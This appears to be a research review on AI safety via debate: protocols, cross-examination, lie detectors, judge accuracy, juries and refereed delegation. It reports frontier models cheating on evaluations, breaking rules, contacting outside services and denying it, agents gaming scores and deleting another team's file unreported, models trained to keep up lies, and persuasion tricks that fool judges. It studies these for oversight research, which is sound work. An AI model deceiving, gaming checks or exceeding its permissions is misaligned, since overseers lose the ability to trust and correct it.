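1. Alice states a probability for the next step. For example, she says there is a 75% chance that a person would call a certain study flawed.
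2. The debaters draw the result at random. Alice asks a copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a copy of Alice for another. They add the two and drop any whole number. If the copies answer 0.62 and 0.71, the sum is 1.33, which becomes 0.33. This is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed and the review leaves it out.
3. Bob accepts Alice's probability or challenges it. If he accepts, the debate moves to the next step, which builds on the results so far.
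4. If Bob challenges, the judge asks a sample of people about that step alone. Alice loses if her probability is too far from the share who agree, and otherwise Bob loses.
5. If Bob never challenges, the result of the last step decides the debate.

The draw is fair if one of the two numbers is truly random and the other doesn't depend on it, so each debater questions a copy that answers without seeing the other number. Alice can then cheat only by misstating a probability, and Bob can compare each stated probability with his own estimate.

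The protocol guarantees the honest side only a 60% chance of winning, largely because the plan's answer can vary. A plan that gives "yes" two-thirds of the time gives "no" the other third, even when both debaters are honest. If the honest side wins just 60% of the time, the overseer needs to take the majority verdict of about 130 independent runs to be right 99% of the time.

The proof also requires great precision. In the case that needs about 20 million ratings, the judge rejects Alice's figure if it differs from the sample by a sixth of a percentage point. To follow the honest strategy, Alice has to predict people's opinions to within a twelfth of a point. If the conclusion were ten times as sensitive to those opinions, the number of ratings needed would rise to about 2 billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debaters could manage with rougher predictions, and what happens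 if human judgement is wrong on some questions. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* adds that a correct verdict does not determine what else a debater conveys by choosing which true statements to make.

### Questioning language models about facts

Cross-examination did well in an early test on language models, *LM vs LM* (2023). An examiner model reads a claim by another model, asks questions about it, follows up for at most five turns, and then declares the claim correct or incorrect. In one example, a model claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asked who the god of marriage is, the model answered Hymenaeus, so the examiner rejected the claim. With the models of the time, the method caught more than 70% of false claims, and more than 80% of the claims it rejected were false.

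Suppose that 200 of 1,000 claims are false, which is roughly ChatGPT's rate on the two easier sets of questions in that study. An examiner that just reached those percentages would reject 140 of the false claims and 35 of the true ones. Of the 825 claims that passed, 60 would be false, so passing would lower the probability that a claim is false from 20% to about 7%.

Cross-examination works well when a model is guessing, because its guesses tend to change from one question to the next. But models also repeat some errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looked for wrong answers that a model repeated, in substance, in all 15 further attempts at the same question. In two model families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more.

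Tan and colleagues then tested a detector that measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. They scored it by the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, the detector scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied and between 0.36 and 0.54 on repeated errors. Some scores were below 0.5, presumably because the models' correct answers varied at least a little, while the repeated errors by definition didn't.

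*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that more than 68% of the errors models made with at least 95% confidence persisted through ten further attempts. Agreement between attempts scored only 0.535 for one model and 0.516 for another at separating these errors from confident correct answers. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, conclude that detection methods "detect consistency, not correctness". They also found inconsistency of more than 50% on some benchmarks, including the medical benchmark Med-HALT. With inconsistency this common, a contradiction is weak evidence that a model lied. It shows that at least one answer is false, but not which one, and the model may just be unsure.

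Most of these tests repeat a question, whereas a good cross-examiner asks different ones. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tests an 8-billion-parameter model on questions about scientists that it often gets wrong even though it can give both relevant facts separately. When the model knew both facts, methods based on its uncertainty scored between 0.52 and 0.59. An examiner who asked for each fact separately and compared the replies with the original answer would probably catch more of these errors.

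Using a different model as the examiner could also help. In tests by Tan and colleagues, a larger model from another family consistently made only 9.6% of the errors that one of the tested models repeated. Adding signals from a second model's internal activity improved the detection of repeated errors for all four models tested. But the improvement came from information in the second model, not from any inconsistency in the first.

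### False accounts that hold together

In the example with 1,000 claims, passing the examination was informative because false claims failed more often than true ones. If false claims passed as often as true ones, 20% of the claims that passed would still be false. This could happen if a system sincerely believed something false or had prepared a consistent lie.

*What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (2025) describes a way to look for sincere but mistaken beliefs. Researchers have several models write true and false statements about a subject, then ask each model to tell the two apart. A model with a mistaken but consistent picture of the subject will do well on its own statements and badly on those from other models, so it would look reliable if questioned only about its own account.

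A prepared lie is harder to catch, because the liar can plan for the questions. Suppose Alice has hidden a back door in a program and decided in advance to describe it as an error log. A copy of her made after that decision can answer questions by working out what an error log would do. Even copies made before the decision might invent the same story, because they are the same model. In a debate, cross-examination would still help Bob by holding Alice to her story. He could look for code that does something an error log would never do, such as accept a password, and show it to the judge. But if neither he nor the judge could check any part of the story against the program, her consistent answers would show only that she had prepared well.

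In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models to keep up a lie of this kind. One model believes the user is female but, when asked, says it has no information about the user's gender. When the user asks it to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it chooses the feminine forms. An examiner could find the contradiction by comparing several translations with the denial. One translation would prove little, because the model has to choose either masculine or feminine forms. A more careful liar could vary its choices so that the translations didn't contradict its denial.

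Cooney and colleagues also tested automated lie detectors, including some that ask the model follow-up questions. They measured each detector's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers. Guessing scores 0.5. Three detectors that use a model's internal activity or output probabilities had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85 when a prompt had told the model to lie. Across 13 models that lied because of their training, their scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The best of the three uses the model's internal activity while the model answers a question about whether it lied. A fourth detector, which uses the model's written reasoning, scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had built models whose reasoning revealed what they believed.

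Researchers have concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. Even a perfect lie detector would miss a false statement that the model believes. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green, which is lying only if it still believes otherwise.

Consistency might still be a useful sign if consistent systems tended to be more accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) finds some support for this. It checks forecasters for contradictions, like giving a 60% chance of rain and a 50% chance of a dry day. Across the forecasters tested, scores on some of these checks correlated strongly with accuracy once the outcomes were known.

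*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) finds the opposite pattern in medicine. In 440 combinations of model and concept, models that applied concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to medical mistakes than other models with similar scores on a medical benchmark. The pattern held between models but not within a single model. The two studies measure different kinds of consistency, so both could be right. Together they suggest that an overseer shouldn't assume the more consistent of two systems is more accurate.

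Researchers can discover such correlations only where they can find out the right answers. The two forecasters discussed earlier give a 60% and a 10% chance of rain every day, when the true chance is 50%. If the first always gives a 40% chance of a dry day and the second always gives 90%, neither contradicts himself, and questioning them would not show that either is wrong. Cross-calibration can reject both because it compares their forecasts with the weather. When two AI systems give consistent but conflicting accounts of something nobody can observe, further cross-examination may produce no contradiction, and the judge has to decide between them on other grounds.

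## Can the judge tell which side is right?

When cross-examination turns up no contradiction, the verdict depends on how well the judge weighs the arguments. To measure this, researchers usually give one debater the correct answer to defend and the other a wrong one. Because this setup guarantees that one side argues for the truth, these experiments test the judge but not the assumption that one side is honest.

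A good score in such an experiment doesn't show how well the judge would do when both debaters are wrong. When exactly one answer is correct, the judge only has to pick the better case, but when both are wrong, the judge has to notice that neither case is good enough. A judge who always picked the more convincing side could score 90% in the experiment and still be wrong about every pair of wrong answers. If both answers were wrong in one debate out of five and the judge had to name a winner, accuracy would fall from 90% to 72%. If the judge could reject both answers, the 90% score wouldn't show how often the judge would do so.

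The results of early experiments depended heavily on whether the judge could read the disputed text. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about long passages. A year later, Michael and colleagues let only the debaters read the short story in question, and debate beat consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that many of the judges' errors in those consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues also hid the text from the judge, but used language models as debaters. Debate helped again, and people were better judges than language models under every protocol. Kenton and colleagues (2024) then added mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full.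 Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank, and it didn't consistently beat a judge who answered alone. This suggests that debaters had helped partly by quoting passages the judge couldn't see, which is little use to an overseer who can see a whole program but can't tell whether it is sound.

### People and models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. The researchers chose it because it outperformed the model judges on standard benchmarks, and they recruited human judges who weren't experts on the topics. Claude's advantage over the judges could therefore include persuasiveness as well as knowledge. The debaters argued about little-known developments in science and technology. In one debate, for example, one side said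 that US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the other said that it focused on exploratory research. Each debater made three statements of up to 100 words. The judges chose between the two claims and rated their confidence both before and after the debate. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the judges began with a mistaken view of the topic.

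In the human part of the study, 507 participants each gave one verdict. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Accuracy was about the same before consultancy (51.3%) and after it (48.8%). Judges who read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related claim were right 58.4% of the time. They may have learned something about the wider topic, but this score was not significantly above chance.

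The gain from debate is encouraging, but the final accuracy of 57.6% is low. With about a hundred people in each condition, it isn't clearly better than tossing a coin. The judges who read debates also started out ten points less accurate than those who read consultancies, and part of their improvement may have come from people changing an unlucky first guess. In the first section's calculation, where each system has an even chance of being honest, a judge with this accuracy would raise the winner's probability of honesty from 0.50 to only 0.54.

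Judges' confidence helped to separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones. Carro and colleagues pooled verdicts from several conditions and found that 61.3% were correct. When judges rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74.0% of their verdicts were correct. A threshold of 85 raised this to 75.0% but kept only 27.6% of all verdicts. An overseer could treat verdicts below the threshold as undecided, just as an error-free test of two forecasters must sometimes leave the result undecided.

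Language models had mixed results as judges of the same debates:

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Most of the models probably knew the facts already, so they had little to gain. People improved the most, but even after a debate they were less accurate than any of these models were before one.

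To study models that start out wrong, the researchers instructed them to hold a mistaken view of the topic. Debate then lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 16.7% to 5.6% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers also told the models to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so some of these differences may come from how each model handles conflicting instructions. A model that had learned a falsehood in training might respond differently.

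### Two wrong debaters

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported an experiment in which the debaters chose their own answers, so both could be wrong. Two copies of a stronger model each attempted a programming task or a visual puzzle, then defended their solutions before a weaker model acting as judge. The judge could approve both solutions, one or neither. The researchers could check every verdict because the programs had tests and the puzzles had exact solutions.

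Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, about the same in four and better in one. When the researchers removed all the speeches and showed the judge only the solutions, its verdicts were at least as accurate in nearly every condition. The judge had benefited from seeing a stronger model's answer, but not from the argument about it.

The damage was greatest when neither solution was correct. On programming tasks with models from the GPT-5 family, the judge was right about such pairs 62% of the time after two separate consultancies and only 11% of the time after a debate. It approved 30% of wrong programs when it saw no speeches, 39% after consultancies and 90% after debates. Elasky and Nakasako think that when the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections, it concluded that one of them must be right.

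Overall accuracy can hide this problem. Both programs were correct in 82% of these rounds, so a judge who approved everything without reading it would have been right at least 82% of the time. An overseer who saw only the judge's accuracy might think the judge was good at spotting errors.

One result was encouraging for debate. When the debaters wrote four versions of each speech and used the one that scored highest, accuracy under debate rose from 72.6% to 80.1% on one set of puzzles, while accuracy under consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. The arguments also helped the researchers, because models that examined each other's programs often exposed ambiguities in the tasks. The researchers eventually found broken tests in 171 of the 1,140 original tasks and unclear instructions in 208.

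*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why arguments might add nothing. Suppose the judge ignores the speeches and decides from the solutions alone. Then neither debater can gain by saying anything informative, and if the speeches contain no information, the judge is right to ignore them. This is an equilibrium because nobody gains by changing strategy alone, so wanting to win doesn't guarantee that debaters will help the judge.

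The argument applies to statements that debaters can make freely and the judge can't check. But in the prime-counting game, the judge can divide 1,023 by 3, so an argument that ends in that division is informative whatever the debaters' motives. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that competitive debate was useful in other experiments. In their own tests, the task was to judge whether an AI system's response contained a mistake. For four of six pairs of models, debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better model working alone. Debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims.

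Chen and colleagues got better results by asking the debaters to cooperate, add missing evidence and concede good points. They also give a proof that cooperation is at least as good as competition, but it compares the best equilibrium under cooperation with the worst under competition. The proof also assumes that cooperating debaters want to inform the judge, and an overseer can't assume that about a system that may be deceptive.

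### When a critic helps

Elasky and Nakasako found a more useful arrangement in later work with Naman Goyal, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026). One system proposes an answer, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. The judge then decides whether the answer is correct, without having to name a winner.

The researchers tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on 976 programming problems or 120 visual puzzles. They scored the judge on recognizing correct and incorrect answers, with equal weight for each. For three pairs, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points over consultancy, though one of these gains fell to 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The other two pairs showed no clear benefit.

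With the larger Qwen models, about 26% of the proposed programs were wrong. The judge approved roughly 60% of those after a consultancy and a third after a debate, and rejected about 5% of the correct programs in either case. A program therefore had a 74% chance of being correct before the verdict, about 81% if the judge approved it after a consultancy, and about 89% if the judge approved it after a debate. The judge's approval is real evidence that a program is correct, but the researchers could calculate these chances only because they knew which programs worked.

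The critic helped when it was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. With a stronger judge, the benefit of debate between the larger Qwen debaters fell from 14 points to 3, because the stronger judge scored higher without a debate and hardly any differently after one.

A good critic also needs a judge that checks its claims. In one debate, a program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the correct output was 1. The critic pointed to this input but misquoted the program's output as 0. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for that case and approved the program with 99% confidence. When this pair of models reached a correct verdict, the judge had done its own checking 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. The critic's presence seems to have led the judge to check less.

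Rebuttals after the critic's opening made almost no difference. For the three pairs that benefited, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it read the whole debate or only that opening. Rebuttals may matter more in training, since *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that an extra round helped a weak judge when the debaters learned from its verdicts.

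Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal suggest that before using debate, an overseer should test whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. This is sensible, but the overseer can compare their accuracy only on questions with known answers. The researchers also derived these two conditions from five pairs of models, so the conditions may not hold on other tasks.

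### Why judges approve wrong answers

In that study, wrongly approved answers made up at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of 20 combinations of models and protocols. *SLMJury* (2026) found a similar but smaller imbalance, with wrong approvals making up 60% to 65% of the errors of the three best small models it tested. This is partly because most of the answers are correct, so a judge that is unsure will often be right to approve. But approving when unsure also lets through incorrect answers, which are the ones an overseer most needs to catch.

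Approving a wrong answer also takes less work than rejecting a right one. In the visual puzzles, a solver has to infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid. The judge usually accepted the proposer's rule without testing it, then confirmed that the answer followed from it. This pattern appeared in 89% to 100% of the wrong approvals on puzzles. A proposer that applies a false rule consistently will pass such a check.

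When judging programs, judges often repeated a debater's claim as though they had verified it, or tried only the inputs the debaters had mentioned. A program with a hidden flaw could pass every example in the transcript. The debaters therefore influence what the judge checks as well as what the judge believes.

A judge usually has to build a faulty case against a correct answer to reject it. In one debate, both debaters correctly described how a program worked. The judge rejected their description, claiming that one instruction would corrupt the data when a certain value was −1, but the line above that instruction prevented this. The researchers had originally prompted the judge to look for its own counterexamples, which may have encouraged it to invent one.

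Critics made the same kinds of mistakes. Depending on the models, they endorsed a wrong answer in 7% to 20% of debates and objected to a correct one in 1% to 11%. On puzzles, invented objections were rare, probably because the judge could compare a false rule with several examples. A false account of what a program does is easier to believe if nobody runs the program. A single language model sorted these errors into types and no human checked its labels, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large differences between tasks.

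### Persuasive tricks and partial checks

The debaters in these experiments weren't trying to exploit known weaknesses in human judgement. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. A debater who cared only about winning would have good reason to exploit that bias.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested four tricks a debater might use to sway a judge. The debates were about four detective stories with known culprits. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had to keep to the facts of the story. In some debates, one side also put its preferred information first, committed logical fallacies, used professional-sounding jargon or spoke at greater length. Sometimes the correct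 side used the trick and sometimes the wrong side did. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate.

The tricks shifted verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. Moving the tricks from one side to the other would change the verdicts by about twice as much. The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, so the study doesn't show which tricks work.

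The researchers kept an altered debate only if the trick had moved at least one of six language models and had moved none the other way. The 8.6 points may therefore overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric. However, rewarding a system for winning would select for tricks in a similar way, because the system would keep using whatever had worked.

About 30% of participants correctly identified the side that was using a trick, and 48% of them had voted for that side, compared with 63% of the other participants. Noticing the trick may have helped them resist it, but participants were asked about this after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

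Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But that side always spoke first in one pair of stories and always second in the other, so the second pair may just have been harder. Together, the figures imply an overall accuracy of only about 52%, perhaps because the researchers had chosen the innocent suspect whom readers of each story most often accused.

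Limited fact-checking doesn't always help judges, even though letting them check facts for themselves is the most obvious defence. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, first asked 192 people to answer difficult questions, on subjects such as contract law and surgery, after a conversation with GPT-3.5. People who talked to the model were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they also saw its arguments for both possible answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done at least as well by accepting its answers.

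In the main experiment, 106 people researched GPT-4's answers online, and half of them also received suggested questions to investigate. The suggestions gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues point out that they tested only simple forms of assistance, and their results provide little evidence about longer debates. But the results show that checking an answer can strengthen a mistaken belief in it.

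A debater could also exploit a judge who has time for only a few checks. Suppose the judge can look up one statement from each side. A dishonest debater fills its speech with true but irrelevant statements, and the judge confirms one of them. If the judge takes this as support for the debater's conclusion, the check has made the verdict worse. Checks are most useful when the conclusion depends on the statement being checked.

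### Would a jury do better?

Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in 2026 that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. They were concerned with debates that narrow a dispute step by step, in which the debaters help choose the point that the judge finally decides. They suggested diverse juries as a possible remedy, according to Carro and colleagues.

Suppose a debate could end at any of 1,000 small claims, and the judge is wrong about 50 of them. If the errors were random, the overseer could repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. But if the judge is always wrong about the same 50 claims, a dishonest debater can try to steer every debate towards one of them, and the judge's 95% accuracy on a random claim would offer little protection.

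If each juror held 50 mistaken beliefs that overlapped with the other jurors' only by chance, a majority of three jurors would be wrong about roughly seven of the 1,000 claims. With seven jurors, the expected number would fall to about 0.2, so a dishonest debater would usually find nothing to exploit. But if all seven jurors held the same mistaken beliefs, the majority would still be wrong about all 50.

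Adding jurors can make a shared bias more harmful. If 101 independent jurors each have a 57.6% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. If some feature of the debate lowers each juror's chance to 41%, the majority will be right only about 3% of the time. An overseer could counter some biases by varying how the jurors see the debate, such as by showing half of them the speeches in the opposite order.

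*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes several ways to combine people's judgements, such as weighting them by confidence or letting people discuss first. Carro and colleagues tested both. They grouped human judges and recalculated the results as majority votes. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When more confident judges had more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in the human study. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after people had talked it over.

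This supports using human juries, although even 65.3% would raise the winner's probability of honesty only from 0.50 to 0.58 in the earlier example. The votes also came from reanalyzing existing verdicts, and the researchers didn't recruit separate juries to confirm the result.

Juries of language models did less well. In panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, voting after a debate did not significantly improve results, and expanding the panel from three judges to seven did not reliably help. Voudouris and colleagues had predicted this for jurors with the same biases, but the experiment's design made it likely anyway. The researchers told some copies to hold a correct view and others a mistaken one, and in half the panels the mistaken view had a majority of one. If most copies kept their assigned view, a majority vote would be right about half the time, whatever the size of the panel.

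When three judges that were copies of the same model had to reach a consensus through discussion, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of three copies that could remain divided, judges in the minority gave in 25.8% of the time when they were right and 17.7% of the time when they were wrong. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, where minority judges gave in 18.7% of the time when right and 25.8% when wrong. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% when the models were different, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% when they were copies.

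These results give some support to diverse juries, but the researchers never tested voting in diverse panels, the setup closest to the calculation above. The diverse judges also had personas that differed in traits such as age and background, so the benefit may not have come from using different models. Different models can also share errors.

The debaters in this study had to defend fixed statements, so they couldn't look for claims that would fool the jury. To test whether a jury can withstand the attack Voudouris and colleagues describe, researchers would have to let a dishonest debater study the jurors and steer the debate towards whatever most of them get wrong.

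## How likely is it that at least one system is honest?

Even a jury that made no mistakes would help little if both debaters lied and neither exposed the other. An overseer therefore needs reason to believe that at least one system is honest and able to make its case. Computer scientists make a similar assumption in a much simpler setting when they send work to computers they don't trust.

### One honest server is enough

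Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013), in *Refereed delegation of computation*, consider a client who asks several servers to carry out the same long calculation, which she can't repeat herself. She can determine the correct result as long as at least one server is honest, meaning that it runs the program exactly as she specified. She doesn't have to know which server is honest.

Suppose she wants the total of 1,024 receipts, and servers A and B return different totals. She asks each for its running total after 512 receipts. If the two figures match, the servers first diverged later, so she asks for the total after 768. If they differ, she asks for the total after 256. *VerSum*, by van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, describes this as a binary search for the first disputed step. After ten questions, she might learn that the servers agree up to receipt 700 and disagree at receipt 701. She then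 adds receipt 701 to the agreed total herself and rejects the server that got it wrong. Each figure is binding, so a server can't revise it later.

An honest server never gets a step wrong, so it survives every comparison. The client could get the correct total from 100 servers even if 99 of them conspired against her, whereas a majority vote would give her the conspirators' total.

The guarantee fails when no server is honest. Suppose A misreads receipt 701 and B misreads receipt 900. The search leads to receipt 701, where A is wrong, so the client rejects A and accepts B's false total. She can't distinguish this from a dispute that an honest B has won. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to neural network training and acknowledges this limitation. If every server is dishonest, the client exposes all but one and accepts the last one's incorrect output. If A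 and B return the same false total, she has no dispute to investigate.

It is reasonable to assume that at least one of several rented computers is honest. Van den Hooff and colleagues assume that the companies running the servers are honest but that an attacker may have taken over some of the machines. If an attacker has a 10% chance of controlling each of three independent servers, the chance of controlling all three is only 0.1%. If one password opened all three, that chance would be 10%. Two copies of an AI model are closer to the second case, because whatever made one copy dishonest is also present in the other.

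A server that runs a client's program gets the right answer without needing to know anything else. Even then, honest servers can disagree slightly, because different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently. Arun and colleagues had to write software that forces every chip to use the same order, which added about 60% overhead to running or training a model with a billion parameters. AI systems also answer questions that no fixed program settles, such as whether a research plan will succeed. If an overseer asks two systems such a question, they may honestly disagree at every step, so their disagreement doesn't show that either is lying, and an honest system may still be wrong.

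*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) applies the idea to a question closer to AI oversight, which of two models is more accurate. In its example, the models predict how proteins interact, and checking each prediction takes an expensive experiment. In the simplest version of the method, the client draws a random sample of cases and two advisers report what the experiments would show. If the reports differ anywhere, she runs one of the disputed experiments and then relies on the adviser who was right about it. If one adviser is honest, she can run that one experiment instead of one for every case in the sample. If both have invented their results, she may expose one and then compare the models using the other's invented results.

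The same paper offers a different premise, that the advisers compete and only one can win. Canetti and colleagues note that methods like theirs often seem to keep working when both sides are strategic and have opposed goals, although their formal definition requires one side to follow the rules. An overseer of AI systems could likewise argue that some system is honest by disposition, or try to make exposing a lie the best way to win.

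### How honest are current systems?

Recent evaluations give some idea of how often AI systems behave dishonestly. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on five frontier models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The models had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. Cheating meant breaking the task's rules, for instance by looking up a solution online or attacking a system that wasn't a target.

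GPT-5.4 tried to cheat most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8%, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same tests. AISI cautioned that cheating doesn't imply a human-like intention to deceive. The denials are more direct evidence of dishonesty, although a model might deny breaking a rule because it doesn't recognize that it has. Reading the models' written reasoning didn't reveal all of the cheating.

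Suppose an overseer gives the same task to GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview. If they cheated independently, both would cheat in about 1.1% of runs (0.141 × 0.078). If they tended to cheat on the same tasks, the figure could be as high as 7.8%. With two copies of GPT-5.4, it could reach 14.1%. At these rates, at least one system would follow the rules in most runs, however similar the two were.

The average can be misleading because some tasks give every system a reason to break the rules. In one AISI test, a configuration error made the task impossible to complete properly. The model kept looking for a solution and eventually wrote code that contacted internet services outside AISI's systems. A second model in the same position would have had the same reason to break the rules.

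Systems differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios that gave agents a chance to satisfy the scoring system without doing the job properly. In one, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the scoring in 0.8% of tests and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. On tasks like these, any pair that includes GPT-6.2 Astra would have a well-behaved member at least 99.2% of the time. But an overseer who knew this could give the task to GPT-6.2 Astra alone. The assumption that at least one system is honest is most useful when the overseer has good reason to believe it but can't tell which system is honest.

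Other recent evidence is harder to turn into a probability. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, August 2026) describes a UK evaluation in which agents took unauthorized actions online. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The two reports are compatible, because a system can deceive people occasionally without being likely to cause a catastrophe. An overseer can't infer from the company's assessment how often two systems would both deceive her about the same question.

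### Assigned sides and copies

Experiments that assign one debater the correct answer make the assumption that at least one system is honest true by design. When nobody knows the correct answer, experimenters can't assign it, and both debaters may end up defending false answers.

Letting the debaters choose their own answers avoids forcing either to lie, but copies of one model tend to choose the same answer. *Research update* (Wells and colleagues, 2026) found that two debaters often presented essentially the same solution to a problem, then either agreed or argued about superficial details. If the debaters share a false belief or a reason to lie, neither has anything to expose.

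Researchers therefore often give the copies different jobs. One proposes an answer, and the other, the critic, earns a reward if the judge rejects it. If the critic always objects, one of the two must be right about whether the answer is correct. This would be true even if the critic called every answer wrong without reading it, so the judge learns something only if the critic makes a better case against wrong answers than against right ones.

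### Do debaters argue better for what they believe?

A system willing to lie might still be less persuasive when it lies. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, point out that experiments with assigned answers don't test this, because a debater can sincerely believe the wrong answer it has to defend. They instead asked four language models about moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. Each model answered every question five times and then answered reworded versions. They dropped any question on which a model was inconsistent, which left 145 of 300, and treated the remaining answers as the models' beliefs.

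The four models then debated the questions before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. This supports the central claim of debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

The judge's own opinions could also explain much of the result. In repeated debates on the same question, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. If the debaters mostly shared the judge's opinions, as models with similar training might, they would win more often when defending their own beliefs, even without arguing any better. This explanation fits a separate comparison, in which GPT-5 tended to rate a model's arguments against its own belief as clearer and more relevant than the same model's arguments for it. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and produce more elaborate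 arguments, but they don't know whether this human pattern applies to AI.

Before some debates, the researchers told a model that the judge's outlook conflicted with its own belief and asked which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the side they expected the judge to prefer, but they rarely abandoned their own view without a description of the judge. A debater that can choose its answer may therefore choose whatever the judge already believes, and its opponent has the same reason to do so.

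### Training with a critic

Debaters might not need an honest disposition if they are rewarded for exposing errors. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found early support for this. Training debaters against copies of themselves raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training a consultant to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no similar gain. But the researchers assigned the answers that debaters defended, so the experiment couldn't show whether debaters would learn to choose correct ones.

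Researchers at Google DeepMind tested that in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model learns to give answers that another model, the judge, rates highly. The danger is reward hacking, which here means learning to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving the problem.

The team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. In the debate version, one copy of the model (Alice) wrote a solution and another (Bob) wrote a short critique. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest.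 The team had an answer key but used it only to measure progress and to train a separate model for comparison.

| What determined the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, without a critique | 72.6% |
| The judge, after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The answer key | 77.3% |

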